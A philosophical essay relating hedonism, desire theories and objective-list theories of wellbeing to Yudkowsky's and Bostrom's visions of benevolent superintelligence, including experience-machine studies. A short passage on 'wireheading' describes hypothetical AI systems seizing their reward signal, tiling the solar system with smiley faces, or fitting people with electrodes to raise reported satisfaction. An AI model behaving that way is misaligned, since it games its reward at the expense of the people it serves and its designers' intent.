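# Theories of wellbeing behind three visions of benevolent superintelligence

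## The three visions, the three theories of wellbeing and the meaning of wireheading

A theory of wellbeing is an account of what is good for a person in itself, rather than as a means to something else. Philosophers have argued over such theories since Plato, mostly with ordinary lives in mind. The question becomes stranger with superintelligence, an artificial intelligence far more capable than any human, because it could change almost anything about a life, including how it feels to live it. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nick Bostrom have between them produced three well-known visions of what such a machine might do for people if all went well. Each vision relies on a view of wellbeing that its author does not set out and defend as a theory.

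Suppose a superintelligence fits every person on Earth with an electrode that produces bliss. The bliss never fades, and everyone reports complete satisfaction. Someone who thinks that only pleasure is good for people has to say that the electrode has helped them. Someone who thinks that people do well when they get what they want will say that it depends on what each person wanted, and a woman who wanted to finish a proof or raise a daughter has not got what she wanted. Someone who believes in the value of friendship and knowledge will point out that the electrode supplies neither. All three can agree on every fact about the device and the brains it is wired to and still disagree about whether it has helped.

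### The three visions

The earliest vision comes from *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004), written at the Singularity Institute (later the Machine Intelligence Research Institute). It proposes that a superintelligence act on what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster, were closer to the people they wish they were and had grown up farther together. Yudkowsky starts with the example of Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A because he guesses that the diamond is in it. The diamond is in box B, so giving Fred box A would obey him without helping him. Fred wants box B in the sense that Yudkowsky calls "volition". Coherent extrapolated volition, or CEV, applies this idea to all of humanity. Yudkowsky meant it only as an "initial dynamic", a process the machine starts with to find out which process humanity would prefer instead. The essay therefore contains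 little description of a good life, and Yudkowsky discouraged readers from supplying one. Anyone who wanted to argue on his mailing list about what CEV would produce had to donate to the institute, at rates from $10 for 48 hours to $1,000 for a pass until the Singularity.

A few years later Yudkowsky wrote at length about good lives in a series of essays he called fun theory, now on the discussion site LessWrong. Most date from December 2008 and January 2009, with related pieces going back to 2007. He was answering an old objection to longer lives and better technology, that people with every need met would be bored for ever. His introduction to the series cites George Orwell on authors' failure to imagine utopias where anyone would want to live, and Yudkowsky worried that people will not work towards a future they cannot picture wanting. His summary, *31 Laws of Fun* (2009), is written for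 would-be authors and futurists. He advises them to picture a typical day some months after the good news, to replace drudgery with challenge rather than ease, and to let the inhabitants steer their own lives. Some of the advice concerns storytelling more than wellbeing. For instance, he says that fiction cannot do without pain, but leaves open whether a real future should.

Bostrom is a philosopher who directed Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute until it closed in 2024. In *Deep Utopia*, Bostrom (2024) supposes that people develop superintelligence safely and use it well, and asks what would then give life meaning. In this "solved world", technology has dealt with the practical problems, nobody needs human effort for anything, and human nature has become malleable. Hammerton (2024), in a review of the book, gives the examples of nanobots that could condition a body during sleep, making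 exercise pointless, and brain editing that could install a skill that once took years of study. The book takes the form of fictional lectures interrupted by students. Hammerton warns that it has no central thesis and that Bostrom hedges on several key questions.

These differences of purpose affect how much detail about good lives we can fairly expect from each vision. In 2004 Yudkowsky had reason to say as little as possible about good lives, since he wanted the machine to learn the answer from people, whereas a novelist who takes his later advice has to describe what life in the imagined world is like.

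### Wellbeing and Parfit's division

In everyday use, "wellbeing" usually refers to health. Philosophers use the word more broadly, for how well a person's life is going for that person. Roger Crisp, who wrote the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* entry, stresses the words "good for". The serenity of a Vermeer is a kind of goodness, but it is not good for the painting. Giving money to charity may be morally good, but whether it is also good for the giver is a separate question. Clark, in *Philosophical taxonomies of well-being*, adds that asking what wellbeing is differs from asking what brings it about, much as "what is health?" differs from "is smoking bad for your health?". In this philosophical sense, wellbeing may consist in pleasure, but the two words don't mean the same thing. Even if everyone with an electrode feels wonderful, it is therefore still an open question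 whether their lives are going well.

Most philosophers sort theories of wellbeing into the three families that Derek Parfit set out in an appendix to *Reasons and Persons* (1984).

Hedonism is the theory that wellbeing consists only in pleasure and the absence of pain. In Jeremy Bentham's version, the simplest, the value of a pleasure depends on its duration and intensity. If an evening with Shakespeare and an evening in a hot bath give a person equally long and intense pleasure, they are equally good for that person.

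Desire theories hold that wellbeing consists in getting what one wants. The Happier Lives Institute's *The philosophy of wellbeing* (2020) gives the example of a person who wants to climb Everest. Her desire is satisfied only if she actually climbs it, and she would not settle for merely believing she had. The version that matters most for Yudkowsky is informed-desire theory, which holds that wellbeing consists in getting what one would want if one had the relevant knowledge and reasoned well. The example of Fred and the two boxes shows the appeal of this version, because Fred acts on a desire that rests on a mistake.

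On an objective-list theory, certain things, such as knowledge or friendship, are good for a person whether or not the person wants them. A theorist who includes knowledge on the list will say that a man is somewhat better off for understanding how his country's system of government came about, even if he never cared about it and did not enjoy learning it.

Parfit also saw room for a hybrid theory, on which a life goes well when the person enjoys or wants things that are also objectively worthwhile. Neither the enjoyment nor the worth is enough alone. Clark complains that people who use the threefold scheme mostly overlook this option. He also objects that the scheme omits whole theories, such as L. W. Sumner's, on which a person does well when she is satisfied with her life and the satisfaction does not rest on a fundamental error about it. (A woman who is happy because she falsely believes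 that her husband adores her fails Sumner's condition.) Clark also thinks that the objective list is a catch-all for everything that is neither hedonism nor a desire theory. Crisp, who uses the scheme, grants that it owes something to historical accident. Until desire theories began to emerge in the later nineteenth century, many Western philosophers saw the debate as one between hedonists and everybody else.

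Clark's criticism partly applies to the three visions. An author who never set out to join Parfit's debate may well hold a view that fits more than one of its categories, so assigning each vision to only one will misclassify some of them. The categories are still useful because the three families of theories differ so much on what the electrode does for people.

### The list question and the ground question

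Part of the trouble comes from treating two questions as one. The list question is which things are good for a person, and the ground question is what makes them good. Crisp calls an answer to the list question "substantive" or "enumerative", and an answer to the ground question "explanatory".

A thoroughgoing hedonist holds that pleasure is the only thing that is good for anyone, and that its pleasantness is what makes it good. But someone can accept the first claim without the second. Crisp imagines a person who agrees that pleasure is the only good but thinks it is good because it fulfils human nature. That person is a hedonist about which things are good for people, but not about what makes them good.

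Theorists from different families in Parfit's classification can agree about which things are good for people but disagree about why. For example, a hedonist and a desire theorist might both say that only pleasant experiences are good for people, the hedonist because of how they feel and the desire theorist because people want them and, so far as she can tell, want nothing else for its own sake. In ordinary circumstances the two would give the same advice about nearly everything. But if someone offers the electrode to a monk who has thought hard about this sort of bliss and does not want it, the hedonist still believes that it would do him good. The desire theorist cannot believe this, and she also has to give up her claim that only pleasant experiences are good for people, because the monk wants something other than pleasure.

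Longer lists raise the same issue. People who agree that knowledge and friendship are good for everyone may disagree about why. A perfectionist may say that these things are good because they perfect human nature, and Thomas Hurka has developed a view of this kind. Someone else may appeal to basic human needs, and a desire theorist may say that anybody with enough information would want both. It is also possible to offer no ground at all. The philosopher T. M. Scanlon thinks that a person's good includes success in rational aims and personal relations, but he denies that this is a theory of wellbeing, because a theory would have to explain what unifies the items and how to compare them. Crisp replies that the items already have something in common, since they are all constituents of wellbeing. His reply shows that they belong on one list, but a ground would help more in deciding what else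 belongs there.

The questions are not perfectly distinct, as Crisp admits. A philosopher who says that satisfying desire makes things good could restate the view as a list with one item, the satisfaction of desire. If pleasure is simply any experience that a person wants to continue, hedonism and desire theory also become hard to tell apart. Neither point is a serious problem if an author makes clear both what is good and why.

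Authors often leave this unclear, understandably. The Happier Lives Institute, which studies how to measure and raise wellbeing, observes that a person who is happy, successful, wise and loved does well on every plausible theory. The theories do sometimes diverge in the data. A high income, for example, has a larger effect on how satisfied people are with their lives than on how happy they feel from moment to moment. Such gaps are modest, but the electrode creates a much wider one because it maximizes pleasure while the other candidates for wellbeing decline. Bostrom makes a similar point when he compares his solved world to a particle accelerator, in which extreme conditions expose the basic constituents of people's values.

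### What is good for a person, what makes the world better, and what a machine should do

Even with a complete answer to both questions, we would need two more steps to work out what a superintelligence ought to do with the electrodes.

The first distinction is between what is good for someone and what makes the world better. G. E. Moore rejected this distinction in 1903. He argued that when I call my pleasure "good for me", I can only mean that the pleasure is good or that my having it is good, so the words "for me" add nothing. Crisp answers with a world that contains a single beautiful painting and nobody to see it. That world may have value, but none of the value is good for anyone. A world with one person living a life worth living contains something that is good for someone, and Moore's account omits this difference. Hurka revived Moore's challenge in 2021, and Eden Lin replied to it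 in 2025. If Moore was right, asking whether the electrode helps people is the same as asking whether more bliss makes the world better.

Even those who side with Crisp disagree about how much of the world's value is wellbeing. Welfarists hold that only wellbeing matters in the end. Their opponents point to cases such as punishment, which some people think is right when the offender deserves it, even if it benefits nobody. Similarly, a critic of the electrode might accept that it is good for each person who has one, but still think that a civilisation of contented bodies makes for a poor universe. That judgement would be about the value of the world, so it would not support the claim that the machine had failed the people in it.

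Clark argues that the remaining step, from what is best to what anyone should do, requires theory. One needs an account of any other values at stake, and then a view about how right action relates to good outcomes, such as whether to maximise the good or to pursue it only within the limits set by people's rights. Crisp makes a related point about paternalism, that someone can hold a demanding, even snobbish, view of what makes a life go well and also hold that nobody may push another person towards it. So a superintelligence could be right to let a man have his electrode while knowing that it is bad for him, or right not to give one to an unwilling man who would benefit from it.

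Yudkowsky separates the question of whether an act would help someone from the question of whether to do it. In his example, Fred has a deeply repressed wish to murder Steve. Yudkowsky says that he would not kill Steve in any case, and asks only whether killing Steve, considered by itself, would count as helping Fred. Most of his reasons for giving a machine the goal of CEV are also not about wellbeing. He argues that programmers may have the wrong moral principles and need a way to escape them, that they deserve no larger vote than anyone else, and that a goal favouring one party gives the rest a motive to fight over the first superintelligence. A hedonist could accept all of these reasons and support CEV without changing her mind about wellbeing. Any theory of wellbeing in the proposal therefore has to be found in what Yudkowsky says about helping people, not in his choice of goal.

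### Two uses of "wireheading"

People who write about AI use "wireheading" for two different things. One is a fault in a machine. Engineers often train an AI system with a reward signal, a number that rises when the system does what they want. A system that gains control of the signal may raise the number directly and neglect the task. In 2004, Yudkowsky described an AI built around a reward button, which users press when it pleases them. Such an AI might go on to fill the solar system with ever-larger stored representations of its total reward. He also described an AI trained to make humans smile that covers the solar system with tiny smiley faces. The fault in this second example is a badly chosen target rather than a captured signal. Nobody experiences bliss in either example.

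The other use concerns people, as when LessWrong's *Fun Theory* page applies "wirehead" to a future in which humans stimulate the relevant parts of their brains, feel bliss for eternity and pursue no other experiences. The feeling need not be pleasure, since a sufficiently advanced technology could supply whatever feeling normally accompanies a good thing without the thing itself. Scott Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review* of *Deep Utopia*, suggests that anyone who finds wireheading too meaningless could have "wireheaded-meaning" added. He compares this to the drug trips and mystical visions that some people call the most meaningful experiences of their lives.

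In both uses of "wireheading", a signal no longer indicates what it used to. Engineers chose the machine's reward and know what they meant it to indicate, so they can say that the machine has obtained reward in a way they didn't intend, without asking whether the machine is badly off. But nobody chose what human pleasure should indicate. Evolution attached pleasure to food and company without intending anything, so a person who gets the pleasure without the company hasn't violated any specification. To say that she has missed something, one needs a view about what is good for her.

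The two can occur together. If engineers reward a machine according to how satisfied people say they are, the machine could earn a high reward by fitting people with electrodes. The engineers may be appalled, since they meant something else by satisfaction, but whether the people have lost anything is a separate question, and what follows concerns only that question. "Wireheading" will therefore mean raising a person's pleasure or reported satisfaction by a route that leaves out what makes the life good. This definition needs a theory of wellbeing to specify what makes a life good, and for a strict hedonist, permanent bliss leaves out nothing.

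### Three questions for each vision

Yudkowsky and Bostrom do not state a theory of wellbeing, so we have to infer one from what each of them writes. The first step is to list what he treats as good for people, including things that appear in his pictures of a good future without any argument. The second is to check whether he says these things are good because they feel good, because people would want them, or because of what they are, or whether he gives no reason.

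Those answers often don't settle the matter, because a happy and accomplished life among friends is good on every theory. The most telling evidence comes from cases where a person's feelings don't match what is actually happening or whether she got what she wanted. A person may feel loved by someone who despises her. A novelist may get the lasting readers she wanted but die without learning of it. The best-known case is Robert Nozick's experience machine, which supplies convincing experiences of a life that is not happening.

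Fun theory seems to fit two theories of wellbeing. In his introduction, Yudkowsky says that many properties contribute to a life worth living, which looks like an objective list. He also says that his arguments rest on what readers would want on reflection, which looks like informed desire. In *Free to Optimize* (2009), one of the fun theory essays, he writes that people may want to actually steer their own lives, not just believe that they do, and may want a love affair with a fellow sentient being rather than with a puppet they mistake for one. A hedonist cannot explain why the puppet is worse if the affair feels the same. A desire theorist can say that the lover wanted a real partner and did not get one, and an objective-list theorist can count real love among the goods. These last two would disagree about a lover who knew everything about the puppet and still preferred it.

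## Hedonism and the life of stimulated pleasure

Neither Yudkowsky nor Bostrom reasons as a hedonist throughout. Yudkowsky would refuse a pill that gave him the joy of a scientific discovery without the discovery, and Bostrom ranks pleasure very high among good things but doesn't treat it as the only one. Both still have to address hedonism, because it is the theory of wellbeing under which stimulating pleasure with an electrode looks most like a success.

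Bramble (2016), in *A New Defense of Hedonism about Well-Being*, defines hedonism as the view that any two beings who felt exactly the same pleasures and pains over their whole lives were well off and badly off in exactly the same respects. For example, two violinists might have identical experiences from birth to death, even though one fills concert halls and the other unknowingly plays to rooms of paid actors. A hedonist must say that the second violinist's life went no worse for her than the first's. Under this definition, someone who thought that pain was good for people and pleasure bad would also count as a hedonist, and Bramble invites anyone who minds this to add that pleasure is the good one.

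Bramble's main reason for accepting the verdict on the violinists is the "experience requirement", the claim that nothing can benefit or harm a being unless it affects how her experiences feel. He argues that if fame could benefit a person without affecting her experience, it could also benefit her after she died. But Emily Dickinson's enormous posthumous fame doesn't seem to make her life any less unfortunate, so he concludes that fame cannot benefit anyone in that way. He concedes that this argument is not decisive, since posthumous benefits might exist but be small. Readers who think Dickinson would have lost something if her sister had burned the poems will not accept it.

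### Pleasure as a feeling and pleasure as an attitude

Hedonists disagree about what makes an experience a pleasure. It is what the experience is like to have, on felt-quality accounts, or the fact that the person likes or wants it, on attitude accounts. Bramble considers Chris Heathwood's attitude account the most sophisticated. Heathwood counts an experience as a pleasure if the person wants that very experience, for its own sake, while it is happening.

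The felt-quality account is closer to common sense. People ordinarily suppose that they want an orgasm because it feels good, rather than the other way round. Fred Feldman objects that pleasures have no feeling in common. Lying drowsily on a warm beach feels nothing like drinking a cold beer on a hot day, and an attitude theorist can say that the two share only the person's liking for them. *Hedonism reconsidered* (Crisp, 2006) defends the older view that enjoyment has a "feeling tone" of its own. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Crisp mentions that one way to make sense of this is to compare pleasures with colours, since red and blue look quite different but are both colours.

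Bramble replies to Feldman that people are bad at knowing what they feel. He borrows an example from the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel, who sincerely denies being angry about the washing-up while his wife sees the anger in his face. Similarly, tense people may notice their tension only during a massage. These cases show that a feeling common to all pleasures could escape notice, but they give no reason to think that there is one. Bramble also argues against attitude accounts. If wanting an experience is enough to make it a pleasure, then a neutral sensation could become a pleasure merely because the person came to want it, and her wellbeing would rise with no change in how anything felt. That would violate the experience requirement, which was his reason for being a hedonist.

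The dispute would affect what a machine instructed to follow hedonism did. On a felt-quality account, it would have to change what people feel. On Heathwood's account, it could leave a woman with only a faint hum in her ears and make her badly want the hum to continue. Heathwood's account of pleasure makes him both a hedonist and a desire theorist, but many hedonists and desire theorists would find this case troubling.

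### The argument for the electrode

We can set out the route from hedonism to the electrode as follows:

1. Only pleasure is good for a person, and only pain is bad for her.
2. The more pleasure a life contains, after subtracting the pain, the better it goes.
3. Stimulating a person's brain can give her more pleasure than any other life would.
4. So the stimulated life is the best one for her.

Bramble's definition does not include the second step. He says that pleasures and pains determine how well a life goes, but leaves open how they do so. Bentham accepted the second step, and Crisp's encyclopedia entry illustrates the consequence. A soul waiting in heaven can choose either eighty years of a very fulfilling human life or the life of an oyster, which feels some faint pleasure for as long as the soul likes. Bentham must accept that the oyster's life would be better if it were long enough.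 Some people accept this, but many would choose the human life however long the oyster lived.

John Stuart Mill tried to avoid such results by adding quality to Bentham's two measures, duration and intensity, so that no amount of animal pleasure could match the pleasure of reading Shakespeare. Critics have long replied that if nobility makes a pleasure better, then something other than pleasantness is good for people. Bramble instead gives weight to the diversity of a person's pleasures. A hedonist who follows him can say that ten thousand years of one unvarying pleasure would be a poor life. But this objection applies only to unvaried stimulation, and a superintelligence could presumably vary it.

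### What the lever-pressing rats wanted

The idea that stimulation could outdo every other source of pleasure owes much of its appeal to a 1954 experiment. James Olds and Peter Milner, at McGill University, implanted electrodes in the brains of rats and put each rat in a box with a lever that sent a brief current to its electrode. Rats with electrodes in the septal area spent most of their time pressing the lever, and stopped soon after the experimenters turned off the current. Olds and Milner wrote of "positive reinforcement", which means only that the current made the rats repeat the action. Two years later Olds titled an article in *Scientific American* "Pleasure Centers in the Brain", which went further than the evidence, because a rat's willingness to work for a current does not establish that the current feels good.

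Kent Berridge, a neuroscientist at the University of Michigan, has spent decades separating pleasure from wanting. He used facial reactions to measure pleasure independently of what an animal pursues. Rats, like human babies, lick their lips at sugar and gape at bitter tastes. Berridge and Terry Robinson used a toxin to remove nearly all the dopamine, often called the brain's pleasure chemical, from rats' brains. The rats stopped eating and would have starved without artificial feeding, but they still licked their lips at sugar. In 1991 Berridge and Elliot Valenstein stimulated the lateral hypothalamus, another region that rats will work to have stimulated. The rats ate eagerly but licked their lips at sugar no more than usual, and if anything showed more signs of dislike.

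Berridge calls these two processes "wanting" and "liking". He keeps the quotation marks because neither eating nor lip-licking shows directly what a rat feels. Even so, the results undermine the inference that a rat that presses a lever all day is in bliss, since it may crave the stimulation strongly but enjoy it little.

Silverstein (2000), in *In Defense of Happiness*, imagines that tobacco companies adulterate their cigarettes until nearly everyone wants to smoke for its own sake, more than anything else, although smoking gives nobody any pleasure. When offered a cure, the smokers refuse it. A superintelligence that measured its success by how hard people worked for the next pulse of stimulation could produce such a world and judge that it had succeeded.

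None of this shows that a stimulated life of real pleasure is impossible. Berridge's group also found small regions, in the nucleus accumbens and the ventral pallidum, where opioid drugs make rats lick their lips more at sugar, so an engineer who knew about these regions could target them. It is less clear whether the pleasure would last. *Wireheading Done Right*, an essay sympathetic to the idea, describes how the brain resists euphoria from drugs, with each dose doing less than the one before and withdrawal bringing on the opposite mood. According to the essay, electrodes in the nucleus accumbens seem to avoid both effects, though mice and some people then stimulate themselves so persistently that they neglect food and sleep. This persistence could come from craving rather than pleasure, so it is weak evidence that the pleasure continues.

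A hedonist can therefore count many electrodes as failures, including those that produce craving without pleasure and those whose pleasure soon fades and leaves the person miserable. She can also object to a machine that makes people smile, or say that they are satisfied, while they feel nothing. This is wireheading even by her standards, because it raises reported satisfaction without raising the pleasure that the reports are supposed to indicate.

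### Nozick's experience machine

Critics of hedonism usually attack its claim that only pleasure is good for people, most often with Robert Nozick's experience machine. Nozick introduced the machine in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) and described it again in *The Examined Life* (1989). It gives a person any experiences she likes, such as the experience of writing a great poem or of loving someone who loves her back. In the later version, she enters for the rest of her life and forgets having done so. Everyone else can use a machine too, so nobody needs her to stay behind and help.

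Bramble (2016), in *The Experience Machine*, reduces the argument to two premises, which together imply that hedonism is false: plugging in would not be best for a person, and hedonism entails that it would be. On this reading, Nozick asks what readers would choose only to bring out an intuition about what would be good for them. He does not infer the first premise from people's refusal to plug in. Nozick wrote that "the connection to actuality is important whether or not we desire it". Feldman doubts that the 1974 passage contains the argument, because it discusses what matters to people and never mentions wellbeing, but he concedes that Nozick's later book supports Bramble's reading.

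Other philosophers treat people's refusal to enter the machine as evidence. Weijers and Nicholls (2018), in *Freebie Problem*, set out two of the premises this argument needs. The first is that the vast majority of reasonable people prefer reality to the machine, even when told to ignore their responsibilities to others. The second is that the best explanation for this preference is that reality matters to them for its own sake. The argument must then also show that what matters to people is good for them. Critics could hardly test Nozick's intuition about value by experiment, but they could test both of these premises, and several did from 2010 onwards.

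Nozick's machine gives its user false beliefs about where she is and what she has done, whereas a person with an electrode that only produces bliss may know exactly what is happening to her. An objection that rests entirely on deception would therefore not apply to the electrode.

### Testing the intuition

Most people refuse Nozick's machine, at least when it is described in his own wording. Weijers (2013), in *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!*, gave the 1974 scenario to 79 first-year philosophy and marketing students, and 66 of them preferred reality. Their reasons were not always relevant. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* reports that about a third of those who refused did not accept the terms of the scenario and worried, for example, that the machine might break down. Among those who chose reality in a 2018 study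 by Löhr, 46% of philosophers and 39% of laypeople either resisted the scenario or added to it.

Felipe De Brigard suspected that people were attached to the life they had. In 2010 he published a reversed version of the experience machine. In The Chronicle of Higher Education's retelling, a stranger tells you that your whole life has been a computer program, and you can either leave or stay and forget the conversation. De Brigard varied the life that awaited people outside, with 24 students for each version. When it was life in a maximum-security prison, 87% chose to stay in the machine. When it was the life of a multimillionaire artist in Monaco, 50% stayed. In a third version he told students only that their real life was nothing like the one they had known, and 59% stayed.

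De Brigard attributes these results to status quo bias, an irrational preference for leaving things as they are. The Monaco result is his best evidence, because the students could have had both reality and a great deal of pleasure by leaving, and half still stayed. The prison result is much weaker evidence, because prison would put off a hedonist and most other people too. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites the 13% who chose reality as a sign of the bias without mentioning the prison. *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine* (Rowland 2017) also points out that reversing the scenario doesn't remove the bias but turns it in favour of the machine.

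Weijers tried to neutralise status quo bias with a scenario in which a stranger called Boris learns that he has spent half his life in a machine and half in reality, and that nearly all his best experiences took place in the machine. Weijers asked roughly 80 students what would be "the best thing for Boris to do for himself". About 55% chose the machine, compared with 16% in Nozick's scenario. In the slides for *Experience Machine Experiments* (Weijers, 2018), he attributed 16 points of this 40-point gap to removing irrelevant details, 12 to choosing for a stranger, and the remaining 12, less than a third of the gap, to neutralising the status quo.

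Rowland noticed that Boris's choice is also a choice between more pleasure and less. People who think reality is good for Boris could still send him to the machine if they think so much pleasure outweighs it. Rowland therefore rewrote the story so that Boris would be equally happy either way, and 73 of 81 people recruited online chose reality.

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that Rowland offered no option for saying that the two lives were equally good. It also raises the "freebie problem", which is that if choosing reality means giving up no pleasure, even someone almost sure that hedonism is true should choose it in case hedonism is false. Rowland can partly answer these objections because he asked people to explain their choices. Only one of the 73 said that the choice made no difference, and most wrote that reality mattered in itself. But his result does not show how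 much pleasure people would give up for reality, which is the question in the electrode case.

Later studies suggest that people's answers depend heavily on what else they think they would lose. In 2018 Weijers reported that 42% of 140 Americans would accept a place in a machine as the best thing for themselves. The share was 68% in a separate group of 101 who were told that all their friends and family had already gone into machines of their own. Weijers takes this to show that reality is worth much less to people without their existing relationships. The result doesn't settle what they value in those relationships, because people who stayed behind would lose both real company and the enjoyment of it. In the first group, people who had recently felt depressed were more likely to accept the machine, although Weijers warns that he tested many variables without correcting for how many he tested.

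Two other experiments used cases more like electrode stimulation. Frank Hindriks and Igor Douven (2018) replaced the machine with a pill that changes how a person feels but not how she perceives the world, and acceptance rose from 29% to 53%. In 2021 Inglis asked participants in China about a future in which every sentient being is attached to a device that supplies a constant heroin-like high, with no simulated life. Only 5.3% agreed that this was a good future that we should desire. Inglis concludes that the case refutes hedonism, but he asked whether the future was good, not whether it was good for each person in it. Participants may have been judging the value of such a world, or simply recoiling from the thought of heroin.

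Status quo bias cannot explain Rowland's result, because Boris, the man in his example, has spent equal time in both places and must start a new life whichever he chooses. The bias also doesn't directly threaten the premise that plugging in would not be best for a person. Bramble observes that Nozick could readily admit that people would refuse the machine out of fear or habit. To undermine the argument, a critic has to show that the bias affects people's judgement about what is good for someone, as well as their own choice about whether to plug in.

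In *Reality Doesn't Matter*, De Brigard (2025) still favours psychological explanations, adding risk aversion to status quo bias. He also points to people who find meaning in virtual worlds such as Second Life, but Second Life users meet other real people there, which they could not do in Nozick's machine. Together, the experiments fit a view Rowland describes, that reality is good for people but enough pleasure can outweigh its loss. This view is not hedonism, though someone who held it might still accept an electrode that gave enough pleasure.

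### How hedonists reply

Silverstein accepts that people care about more than how their lives feel, but denies that this shows what is good for them. Some of what they care about may be a kind of value other than wellbeing. A life in the machine may be ugly, or unworthy of a human being, and still go well for the person living it. Nozick's friendly aliens remove the moral reasons for staying out, but no change to the story removes the ugliness. Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer make a similar reply to stories in which two lives feel exactly the same. They say the real life contributes something to the world, and readers may be giving it credit for that.

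Silverstein then tries to explain why people are attached to reality. They learn repeatedly that deception ends in suffering, so they come to want the truth, and eventually they want it for its own sake. They also learn that chasing happiness directly tends not to work. Someone who has learned this will recoil from the machine even though, in this unusual case, it would make her happier. Silverstein goes further and says that if happiness shapes all our desires, the best explanation is that only happiness is good for us.

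The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that this requires people to desire only pleasure, which their refusal of the machine disproves. That is unfair to Silverstein, who expressly allows that people come to want other things for their own sake. Berridge's evidence is a more serious problem, because if the brain can produce wanting without liking, a desire need not get its strength from past enjoyment. Silverstein says he needs happiness to be only a large part of the explanation. That may be enough to cast doubt on the intuition about the machine, but it doesn't support his stronger claim that every desire points towards happiness.

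Crisp instead offers an evolutionary explanation of why we value honesty and accomplishment. Early humans who valued honesty were harder to deceive, and those who cared about accomplishment hunted better and got a larger share of the food. We may have inherited their attitudes whether or not honesty and accomplishment are good for us in themselves. Crisp adds in his encyclopedia entry that a hedonist can welcome such attitudes, since people who believe that reading or playing games is valuable in itself probably get more pleasure from it.

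Bramble, although a hedonist, has doubts about these explanations. People's desire for reality in their own lives does not obviously explain why they judge that it would be good for a stranger. He also asks which intuitions about wellbeing would survive such explanations, since evolution could also explain the belief that pleasure is good. He finds it highly intuitive that plugging in would not be best, yet doubts that he wants contact with reality for its own sake.

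Hedonists can also deny that their theory recommends the machine. Feldman proposes a version on which a pleasure adds more to wellbeing if the person takes it in something true, so the first violinist would be better off than the second. This gives the answer that most people want, but it abandons the claim that only experience can benefit anyone. Bramble considers whether plugging in might amount to death, if the machine has to erase too much memory. But it would still seem bad to be plugged in while asleep, when no memories need erasing. He also suggests that artificial companions, unless they were conscious, could not reproduce the expressions and gestures that the pleasures of love depend on. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that Nozick's machine reproduces those pleasures by stipulation. In any case, a defence that relies on what machines cannot imitate looks weak when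 the machine is a superintelligence.

### Pearce's gradients of bliss

The British philosopher David Pearce wants to engineer far more pleasure than any human now feels, but he argues against using electrodes to produce uniform pleasure. In *The Hedonistic Imperative* (1995), he proposes using biotechnology, including genetic engineering, to abolish suffering in all sentient life. People's moods would still rise and fall with events, but within a much higher range, so a bad day in the future might feel better than the best day does now. Pearce calls these variations "gradients of bliss".

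He gives practical reasons for keeping the gradients. A person who feels equally wonderful whatever happens has no motive to notice danger, correct a mistake or feed her children, and a population that still reproduced would soon replace a population of such people. Someone with a higher baseline can keep her present projects and friendships and enjoy them more. A few people already live somewhat like this, such as those born "hyperthymic", who enjoy life most of the time. *Wireheading Done Right* mentions them and also looks for ways to raise mood without trapping people in a single rewarding activity.

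Pearce's proposal avoids much of what troubles people about the electrode. A woman with a raised baseline still has real friends, still learns things and still gets much of what she wants, so a desire theorist or an objective-list theorist has far less reason to say she has lost out. A strict hedonist, though, values the gradients only as a means, useful while people must look after themselves and one another. If a superintelligence did that for them, every dip in mood would reduce pleasure without protecting anyone. The hedonist would then have to prefer the uniform maximum, unless she agreed with Bramble that variety among pleasures matters or found that people cannot feel intense pleasure without contrast.

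## Informed-desire theories and the problem of changed desires

Near the end of his life, Sigmund Freud refused pain-killing drugs because he preferred thinking in torment to being euphoric and confused. A strict hedonist must conclude that this was bad for him, unless thinking clearly spared him some greater pain. Parfit's appendix *What Makes Someone's Life Go Best* (1984), which divided theories of wellbeing into three families, uses the example to illustrate the alternative view that Freud's life went better if it went as he preferred.

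Desire theories extend this idea from experiences to everything else people want. Heathwood (2014), in *Desire-Fulfillment Theory*, finds it hard to believe that we can benefit someone by giving her things that will never interest her. The philosopher Peter Railton similarly held that whatever is good for a person must be something she would find attractive, at least if she were rational and aware. Economists arrived at desire theory by another route. In 1920 A. C. Pigou still thought welfare consisted of states of consciousness, but he could measure them only indirectly, through people's desires and a money measure. Later economists such as John Harsanyi dropped the states of consciousness and treated people's own preferences as the ultimate test of what is good for them.

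Philosophers call a desire satisfied when what the person wanted has happened, even if she doesn't feel satisfied or know about it. Someone can also feel satisfied without getting what she wanted. A woman in Nozick's experience machine who wants to write a great novel has not written one, however proud she feels of the book she seems to be holding. Parfit's example is someone who strongly wants other people not to deceive him. If they deceive him successfully, his desire is unsatisfied, although he believes otherwise. A desire theorist will therefore not accept a feeling of fulfilment, or a sincere report of it, as proof that someone's life is going well.

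### From actual desires to idealised ones

On the simplest desire theory, it is good for a person to get whatever she actually wants. The theory fails when her desire rests on a false belief. For example, a thirsty woman might reach for a glass of bleach, thinking it is water. She wants water, so we can help her by correcting that belief and leaving the rest of her desires alone. Yudkowsky's Fred, who asks for the wrong box, needs the same correction.

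Some mistakes affect what a person wants for its own sake. Heathwood imagines craving a slice of cherry pie without knowing that he has become severely allergic to cherries. He wants the pie for its own sake, but he would probably stop wanting it if he knew about the allergy. Here too, removing a false belief seems to be enough to correct the desire.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a case that correcting false beliefs doesn't resolve. An orphan has trained as a monk from early childhood. He may now stay in the monastery or leave to work as a cook or a gardener, and he stays because he has no conception of the other two lives. He may have no false beliefs about gardening, but he doesn't know what it would be like, and he might have been better off doing it.

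Richard Brandt's *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979) is the best-known attempt to deal with ignorance as well as error. Brandt asked which desires would survive if a person repeatedly and vividly brought the relevant facts to mind, a process he called "cognitive psychotherapy". Vividness matters because a smoker can recite the statistics on lung cancer without any change in what he wants. Later writers made the requirements stricter. In *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, Shemmer (2011) describes a version in which the person has full information about every life open to her, is intelligent enough to understand it, has experienced living each of those lives, and makes no mistakes in reasoning about means and ends.

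In an informed-desire theory, the information a person is given must not include facts about what is good for her. If it did, an objective-list theorist could say that a fully informed person would know that friendship is good for her and want it for that reason, and the two theories would always agree about what is good for people. They would still disagree about why it is good, as Parfit points out. A desire theorist thinks that deception is bad for people because they don't want to be deceived, whereas an objective-list theorist thinks that its badness is the reason they don't want it.

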